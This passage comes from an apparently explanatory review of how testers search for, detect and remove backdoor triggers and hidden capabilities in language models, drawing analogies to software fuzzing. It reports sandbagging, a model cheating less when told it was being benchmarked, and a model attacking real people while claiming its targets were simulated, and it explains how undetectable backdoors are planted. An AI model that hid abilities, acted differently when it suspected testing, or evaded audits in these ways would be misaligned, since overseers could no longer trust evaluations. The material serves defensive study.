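Trying tokens one after another worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The search required around 3.6 million replies per model.

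The result is reasonable evidence for one-token triggers, because a tester could try the whole vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence for longer phrases, which were in the list only because the researchers put them there. Even a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million possible pairs. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position the trigger had occupied during training, and a real tester wouldn't know that position.

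A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another model, which should have refused harmful requests, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. The method therefore needs the trigger to be much more effective than ordinary tokens, so the abstract's claim that it recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is too strong.

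To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing a refusal or a particular tone. They compared the strength of this interaction with and without each candidate trigger. Planted triggers usually reduced it to less than 80% of its normal value, while most jailbreak tokens didn't. But the paper first gives the cut-off as 70% and then uses 80% for the results, so the method needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

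Some triggers have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into a version of Llama-3.1-8B, using several phrases for Joe Biden as triggers but not his plain name. The backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent American politician". Working inputs are easier to find when the trigger is this broad, but the tester may never learn which trigger the attacker intended. In another group of models, the backdoor responds when the conversation is about a certain person, whatever the wording, so a search through single tokens is unlikely to reveal it.

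The training often failed to install a working backdoor. The best attempt to turn OLMo-3-7B's tone negative worked 5% of the time, while the same kind of backdoor worked 85% of the time in Qwen3-4B. The right value passes a magic-value check every time, but a tester who tries the right trigger once on a model may see nothing. No method in the study reliably revealed every backdoor.

### The Gaperon models' language switch

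Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, learned its triggers during its main training. Its developers planted harmless ones for research, including three Latin words that switch the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how the eight-billion-parameter version recognises them.

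The trigger's three words, nine tokens in all, worked 98.9% of the time in their original order. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the exact reverse worked about 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens across the words left only 12% of prompts leaning towards French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

The trigger therefore depends heavily on spelling but little on word order, apparently because the model assembles each word separately and then adds the results. This hardly helps a search, which still has to find three rare words. Kulumba and colleagues' explanation implies that all three must be present, whereas a single vertical bar was enough for the small gemma model. The longer training might explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

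In a program, the comparison happens at one identifiable instruction. Gaperon spreads it over many attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. No single head in the early layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple language detectors classify as English, so a tester who checked those layers for signs of French would miss it. The final layer turns the signal into French.

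Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon models with one, eight and 24 billion parameters. They ranked attention heads by how much they matter for the trigger, and separately by how much they matter for continuing ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model and language, while chance would produce almost no overlap.

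When a fuzzer passes a magic-value check, it reaches new code. But Gaperon's trigger largely reuses parts of the model that it needs for ordinary French, so a search for unfamiliar activity might find little. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

### Conditions nobody planted

A model can also behave differently under a condition that nobody chose as a trigger. The most troublesome such condition for testers is that the model classifies a prompt as a test, because test prompts often meet this condition and real prompts may not.

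The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Monitoring is different from testing, but both can give a model evidence that it is being watched.

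Future models may give fewer signs that they suspect a test. According to AISI figures reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models could only solve six-minute problems this way. A model that can do so much without writing it down could presumably also recognise a test silently.

Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for signs that they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of transcripts, there was evidence linking the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between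 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these numbers don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the line acted much like a trigger on Fable 5.2, although as far as anyone knows, nobody trained the model to respond to it.

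Belief in a test can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The stated belief may therefore be as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

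If a model suspects a test in all of 10,000 conversations and fails in none, the usual upper bound of three failures in 10,000 applies only to conversations in which it suspects a test. More prompts don't solve this problem. A tester can add a line announcing a test, as peralice did, and see what changes. Removing the suspicion is harder, because the tester doesn't know which details of the set-up cause it.

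## Changing or analysing the model instead of guessing its input

A tester who has a model's weights can change the model itself, much as T-Fuzz reverses a check in a program. Researchers have tried altering a model's activations while it runs, retraining it on a few examples, and adding random noise to its weights. A tester can also try to prove that no bad input exists.

### Describing a bad input without producing it

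In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training left the backdoors in place. The model that wrote the training prompts never produced the real trigger. Some triggers, such as a genuine news page from ten years in the future, are also impossible to produce in advance.

Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task, and Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worked out what this would require. The adversary only has to produce a "pseudo-input", a description of a situation such as "an input showing that the year is 2036". An overseer, such as a person assisted by the model, then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable.

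If *X* is the description, the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on a real input is at least

P(the input fits *X*) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits *X*).

The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest, and training penalises the model accordingly. If one real prompt in 1,000 mentions an election, and the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour on such prompts at 2%, the product is one in 50,000.

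Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. The adversary must be able to easily find one on which a bad model fails, and it must still be feasible for a good model to pass them all. Making one condition easier to meet makes the other harder. "An input that contains *X*" is a fair description, but "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because every model fails it by definition.

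The second probability in the product is the difficult one to estimate. Nobody has the input, so the overseer can't run the model on it and has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without good tools for understanding those internals. Raising doubts about a bad model should be fairly easy, because the overseer can stay suspicious of anything it doesn't understand. Building a capable model that an overseer could understand well enough to clear is much harder.

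Testing alone gives weak assurance even if there is no trigger and the model fails at random. Suppose that the model has behaved acceptably in *m* training steps and that every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in *n* steps of real use is then *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). This is about one half if the model is used for as many steps as it was trained.

### Latent adversarial training

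In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes activations, the numbers computed inside the network, instead of the prompt. If a backdoored model has an internal signal for "the trigger is present", the adversary may be able to switch that signal on without knowing the trigger.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into two parts. The layers up to some point turn an input *x* into activations *f*(*x*), and the remaining layers, *g*, turn those into an output. The adversary looks for the change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that makes the error

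*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*)

as large as possible, where *y* is the right answer. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that change. Unlike tokens, activations can change by tiny amounts, so the adversary can follow the slope much as Angora does.

The first test used an image classifier with eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch stuck onto the picture and four by a natural feature of the image. The researchers trained the classifier on clean images with each method and compared how well it kept its accuracy and lost the backdoors. On a measure combining the two, latent adversarial training improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for the patches but by only 1.5% for the natural features.

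The results on a language model were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B and tested how well latent training and the ordinary method removed the backdoors, using two sets of training text. For text, the ordinary method perturbs the numbers that represent each token. Latent training worked better with one set, and the ordinary method worked better with the other. Each method strengthened the backdoors in some runs, as did training under random perturbations.

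In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary look for a change that produces a particular bad behaviour, here a harmful reply, rather than just any error. They tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored, each with a keyword that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The defenders knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but didn't use the keywords. They trained on a separate collection of harmful and harmless replies.

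A separate model scored the safety of the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. Four of the five models have complete results:

| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after ordinary training | With trigger, after latent training | Without trigger, after latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
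| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, ordinary training made the backdoor slightly stronger, while latent training again worked. But in all four models above, the trigger still lowers the score after latent training, most clearly for "ILoveAppleJuice", so latent training seems to have greatly weakened the backdoors rather than removed them.

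Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test the method on the *Sleeper Agents* models. All the models they used had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the method was hard to tune. The defenders also had a rough idea of the behaviour to remove, which someone looking for a secret loyalty might not have.

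### Backdoor removal since 2024

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how latent adversarial training changes the way a model represents refusal. A newer line of work on unknown backdoors starts from a known trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained models to ignore one trigger and checked whether other triggers stopped working too.

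They used six models from three families, and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switch the output to another language, two change its tone, two change its capitalisation, and two make the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary texts, inserting the trigger into about 1% of them and leaving the text after it unchanged, so that the model learned to continue as if the trigger were absent.

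In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. But removing the other kinds of backdoor left the two fixed-sentence triggers working almost every time.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor. The idea is attractive because it needs no search. But the researchers used the same pattern for all the triggers they added, and an attacker could choose a different one. With both this method and latent training, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

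### Recovering capabilities that a model hides

A model can also hide an ability. Developers and governments test whether models could help with tasks such as a cyberattack, and a model that deliberately does badly on the test would look safer than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model imitates a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. Because they knew the password, they could also measure how much ability there was to recover.

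Fine-tuning on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

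A search through prompts gets no signal from a wrong password, but one correct solution gives the training process a direct signal about which behaviour to strengthen. Training doesn't need the password, just as T-Fuzz doesn't need the magic value behind a check it has reversed.

Good examples aren't always available, such as when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This recovered most of the ability for writing and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model had imitated a weak model that almost never got anything right. When the locked model had learned to output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, because the search had no partial success to build on, like a fuzzer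 at a magic value.

Fine-tuning may have locked these models only superficially. To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number. A more serious concern is that a model that sandbags strategically may be harder to unlock than one that follows a simple password rule.

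### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning requires at least one good answer to the test, but adding random noise to the model's weights requires none. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise should make an honest model worse, but might damage a sandbagging model's habit of underperforming before it damages the model's abilities.

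They added random numbers to the weights at 100 strengths, from barely noticeable to enough to make the model incoherent, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. The result is the improvement ratio

*φ* = (best score with noise) / (score without noise).

The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. It can hardly be below 1, since it takes the best of many attempts. A simple classifier given only this ratio told the two groups apart 96% of the time when tested on models not used in its training.

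The largest ratios may overstate how much knowledge the noise recovered. Most of the models sandbagged because a prompt told them to answer incorrectly, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. A model that follows such a prompt can score well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model with the ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, since no score exceeds 100%. Noise that merely scrambled its answers would therefore raise its score without recovering any knowledge. The increase would still show that something was wrong with the original score, but not how capable the model is.

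Two other results avoid this problem, because the answers were numbers that a model can't easily guess. A password-locked model improved fivefold on school mathematics, though with a large margin of error. In the other test, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but while working it found a note saying that a model that did too well wouldn't be deployed. It then underperformed without being told to. Adding noise raised its score by 52%, compared with 8% when the note said the opposite. This is the most realistic case in the study, but it rests on a single measurement.

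### An auditing game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested such methods against an opposing team. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic formed a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team could give any model odd behaviours to draw suspicion.

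In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, its confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90% for every sandbagger and no more than 50% for every honest model.

| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence, phase one | Phase two |
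|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model on many tasks, unless given a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it do the same on hacking tasks only, and overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages now and then | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Took a small model and padded it with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

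The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin would have done slightly better on average. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. (The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.)

Cedar was hard to catch because it made the same mistakes a weaker model makes, so its transcripts contained nothing odd. In an easier trial game, one sandbagger followed instructions to underperform, and the blue team noticed its implausible errors. The honest models in the main game looked suspicious because of their distracting habits. Yew looked suspicious only because the team expected a bigger model to be more capable.

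Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception, did point to Cedar. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The blue team exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly, for each test, on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been underperforming. The same method would have exposed Oak, whose score on the hacking tasks later rose by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it on those tasks. Training Oak on other tasks didn't help, because it wasn't underperforming on them.

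Honest models improved too. One example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by ten points, so the team continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, most models scored close to 100% after one example. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen.

After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise, which they call "fuzzing" although it varies the weights and not the input. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. That difference is too small to be much use on a single model, and the improvement is far below the roughly twofold one they had seen in models that sandbag because of a prompt. Noise therefore probably worked in the 2024 study in large part because of how most of its models had been made to sandbag.

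Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing sandbagging more than on detecting it. Training on one example of the right task always restored full performance, whether or not anyone could tell which models had been hiding it. The evidence is still thin, since both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model. A model that could detect the training might also stop sandbagging while it lasted and resume afterwards.

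### Harmful states that no input produces

All these methods can produce false alarms like those T-Fuzz produces when it removes a bounds check. The clearest case is latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every possible pattern of activations. An adversary that can change activations by a large enough *ε* could make almost any model write threats, since a model that can write a villain's lines must have activations that lead to threats. A harmful reply under such a change may show only that the model can represent a threat.

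One reply is that a dangerous rule inside a model is objectionable even if nobody can trigger it. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a model that would kill everyone if it saw the solution to a certain logic puzzle. Its developers would be right to object even if they couldn't solve the puzzle.

That is convincing if the tester can read the rule. A change to thousands of activations doesn't come with a readable rule. It may have switched on a dormant rule or assembled the harmful reply from parts that every model has. To tell these apart, a tester could measure how large a change the suspect model needs and compare it with what clean models need, since a backdoored model should need a smaller one. But Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a change, so it is unclear how much smaller would be suspicious.

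False alarms matter less if the tester only wants to retrain the model. In software, someone has to investigate each false bug, whereas in latent training the model learns to behave well in a state that never occurs, which uses some computation and perhaps reduces its ability. In the backdoor experiments, the latent method lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of it against jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, the model's score on the same test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These losses are modest, but developers who train on many false alarms may incur them repeatedly.

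Running a suspected trigger on a model's unchanged weights is the exact equivalent of reproducing a crash on the original program. In the auditing game, the red team had to do this by showing that the password raised a sandbagger's score by at least ten percentage points, but a real tester doesn't have the password. The studies of latent training don't turn their harmful activations back into prompts, so they have no counterpart to T-Fuzz's Crash Analyzer.

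Fine-tuning is a partial substitute. One worked example can hardly teach a model graduate-level chemistry, so if its chemistry score jumps by a lot after training on one, the model probably already had the knowledge. The size of the jump is a less certain measure of how much it already knew. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so training must have added something that the lock wasn't hiding.

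Baobab's ten-point gain was a false alarm for a tester looking for sandbagging, but it correctly showed that the model could do better than its first score. That may be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because anyone who obtains the weights can fine-tune them too.

### Proving that no bad input exists

Solvers can sometimes prove that no input takes a program down a certain path. Formal verification attempts a similar proof for a neural network. The tester specifies a set of inputs and a property of the output, and the tool either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or ends without an answer.

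Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore acts like an "if" in a program. Three of them are enough to build something like a magic-value check:

output = ReLU(1 − 1000 × ReLU(*x* − 0.7) − 1000 × ReLU(0.7 − *x*)).

The output is zero for almost every *x* between 0 and 1, but near 0.7 it rises to a narrow peak of 1. Only one random input in 1,000 gives an output above 0.5. A verification tool can treat each ReLU as either on or off, which gives eight cases, and within each case the network is a set of linear inequalities. Solving one of these cases shows that the output is above 0.5 when *x* is between 0.7 and 0.7005. Random testing would miss a peak a million times narrower, but this method would find it just as easily, apart from rounding errors.

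However, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, which is the same path explosion that occurs in symbolic execution. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to postpone most of the splitting until it is unavoidable. They applied the method to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every case separately would mean about 10^90 cases. The proofs, some of which took hours, included one that the network won't indicate that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

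Tools have improved greatly since then, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020. α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2025, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron's value, and splits the problem into cases only where these limits are too loose to settle the question. The competition's problems have ranged from the drone networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to an image classifier with 138 million. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, so anyone can reproduce the failure on the original network.

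Proofs about larger networks tend to cover narrower properties. For a big image classifier, a typical proof shows that the label of one picture stays the same if its pixels change very slightly. A trigger patch in the corner changes a few pixels by a lot, so such a proof doesn't cover it. The tester could try to prove a property about patches instead, but would have to decide in advance where the patch may be and how large.

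Language models add further obstacles. Even the eight-billion-parameter models in the backdoor studies are almost 60 times the size of that image classifier. They also multiply activations together to calculate attention, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. Finally, the models run again for every token of the reply.

A faster tool would still need a specification. Fuzzer users don't have to write one, because a crash is a failure in any program. "The label doesn't change" and "the network doesn't report a clear path" are easy to write as formulas, but "the reply contains no security vulnerability" isn't. A judge model could replace the formula, and it could be slow and thorough because nobody would need it after the proof was finished. The proof would show only that no reply fails the judge, so the model could still produce bad replies that the judge wrongly accepts. The tester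 would also have to specify what the judge should check for, which is impossible without some idea of what a backdoor would do, such as insert vulnerabilities or favour a politician.

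## Triggers protected by cryptography

Some conditions are easy to check but practically impossible to meet on purpose. Paul Christiano, who proposed relaxed adversarial training, gave an example while discussing how developers could guarantee acceptable behaviour even in the worst case. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, and it is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them by multiplying two numbers, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the bad behaviour, even with a perfect understanding of the model.

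The input could still turn up after the model's release, because someone will probably publish the factors one day, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out. Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, such as an input's hash matching a stored constant.

Some conditions may have no solution. RSA-2048 is known to have factors, but nobody has proved that any input has a SHA-512 hash consisting only of zeros. A tester who found a rule that triggers bad behaviour on such a hash wouldn't know whether the behaviour could ever happen.

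### Finding, detecting and stopping a backdoor

Christiano's example supports only the claim that nobody can find the trigger for a backdoor like this. It leaves open whether someone could tell that the model has a backdoor, or stop the backdoor from working. The adversary in the example understands the model, and so already knows about the backdoor.

Stopping this backdoor would also be fairly easy. A developer could use an ordinary program to test whether any long number in a prompt divides RSA-2048, which takes a tiny fraction of a second and doesn't require knowing the factors in advance. The program would have to detect the factors in every form the model does, such as digits spelled out as words. A developer with access to the weights could also try to remove the rule itself.

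Both defences require someone to notice the rule first. A neural network doesn't come with a list of its rules, and an attacker may have hidden this one. Cryptographers have therefore studied whether a backdoor can stay hidden from a tester who has the entire model.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would show nothing unusual, because applications altered this way almost never occur by chance.

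Goldwasser and colleagues define three properties such a backdoor can have. All three concern people with realistic computing power, which to cryptographers means running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't tell the model from an honestly trained one.
- It is white-box undetectable if the tester can't tell them apart even with a complete description of the model, including all its weights.
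- It is non-replicable if someone who has seen many altered inputs, even ones made at their own request, still can't alter a new input themselves.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a password written into the model's code has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the code can see the password, and anyone who learns it can use it on other inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that much better-hidden backdoors are possible in certain networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove the same for a different class of networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

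The main results from the three papers are:

| Year | Models covered | What the tester can have without detecting the backdoor | Assumption | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures exist | Yes |
| 2022 | Models trained with Random Fourier Features | All weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | No |
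| 2022 | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard | Not claimed |
| 2024 | Any neural network that its developer obfuscates after training | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Yes |
| 2026 | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; Learning With Errors is hard for keeping others from using it | No |

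A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Learning With Errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The continuous version is closely related. Both are at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

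### The 2022 results

The black-box result applies to any classifier. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This holds for every practical search that only queries the model, whether it uses random mutation, a judge's score or another language model. Any future red-teaming tool limited to queries would have to break the signature scheme to find such an input.

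A tester with the weights might still notice the backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable ones for two simple kinds of model. One is the Random Fourier Features method, which passes the data through a fixed random transformation and trains only what comes after it. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random neurons.

In both cases, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the training data, which worked best in the audits for secret loyalties, would reveal nothing here.

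These results also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that never change their answer after a small change to the input. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this method, there is also a backdoored classifier that small changes can fool on every input, and no efficient test can tell it apart from a robust one. A tool that could always determine in reasonable time whether small changes can fool a classifier would be such a test, so it can't exist for these classifiers.

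But a backdoor that nobody can detect may still have triggers that are easy to find. Bogdanov and colleagues note that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether someone without the key could fool the classifier as well as the key holder. For the backdoor based on Continuous Learning With Errors, an outsider can efficiently fool it even better than the key holder can. A tester could therefore find plenty of inputs that fool the model without being able to tell whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

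### Obfuscated networks

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to its models to protect trade secrets or private training data. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size produce the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

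Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if developers obfuscate networks this way after training, a dishonest one can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The result holds for any training method, which makes it much more general than the 2022 white-box results, but the tester has to accept an obfuscated model. A bank that insisted on receiving the ordinary weights would avoid this particular attack.

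Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that they are far too inefficient for practical use. The 2024 paper extends the idea to language models, assuming also that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary text. Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues separately described "unelicitable" backdoors in language models, which a defender can't trigger even with full access to the weights.

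### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

The 2022 and 2024 results protect the backdoor only as long as certain problems remain hard, so a tester who could solve them might detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this limit for some deep networks by making the backdoored models statistically almost the same as models without a backdoor.

Their result depends on three conditions. The network's first layer must be a table of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress *n* input values into a smaller set of *m* values. The remaining layers must not turn small changes into very large ones, or large changes into very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels. Large language models aren't built like this, since developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

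Apart from constants and logarithms, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

√(*m*/*n*).

If the first layer compresses 1,000 values into 10, this gives a distance of about 0.1. A tester guessing whether a model was honest or backdoored would then be right at most about 55% of the time, however much computing power they had. Lowering the distance to 0.01 would require 10,000-fold compression, so the guarantee may be weak for networks that compress their inputs only a little.

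The backdoor also differs from those in the earlier papers, where a small change to the input produces a different answer. Here, the key holder makes a large change to the input that hardly affects the network's output. In an experiment with pictures of clothes, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than replacing it with a picture of another ankle boot did. An attacker could use this to make a harmful input look like a harmless one to a security system.

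The key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), so 100-fold compression contributes a factor of about 10^30. Under the Learning With Errors assumption, nobody else can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. But the same secret change works on every input, so anyone who sees an original and its altered version can recover the change by subtraction and reuse it.

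With unlimited computing power, a tester could find such pairs by trying every possible input. However, honestly trained networks of this kind contain them too, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone had planted a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest that a developer could use a backdoor benignly, to prove that they trained a model. The developer would reveal a secret that nobody else could have found, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs.

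### Stopping a trigger without searching for it

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that neither find the trigger nor determine whether the model has a backdoor. In one, the customer could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training method correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Such a proof is more useful to a customer who only rents computing power than to one who also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

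A customer could also try to damage the backdoor by training the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training.

The third defence adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers over many noisy copies. If the attacker's changes are small, the noise masks them. But the customer has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes, and enough noise to mask those may make the model useless on normal inputs.

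### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A monitor doesn't have to find the trigger in advance if it can recognise it when someone uses it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, which examines the model without any particular input. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection as a game:

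1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from this distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The attacker knows the defender's method, and the defender can read the function's full description. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was normal.

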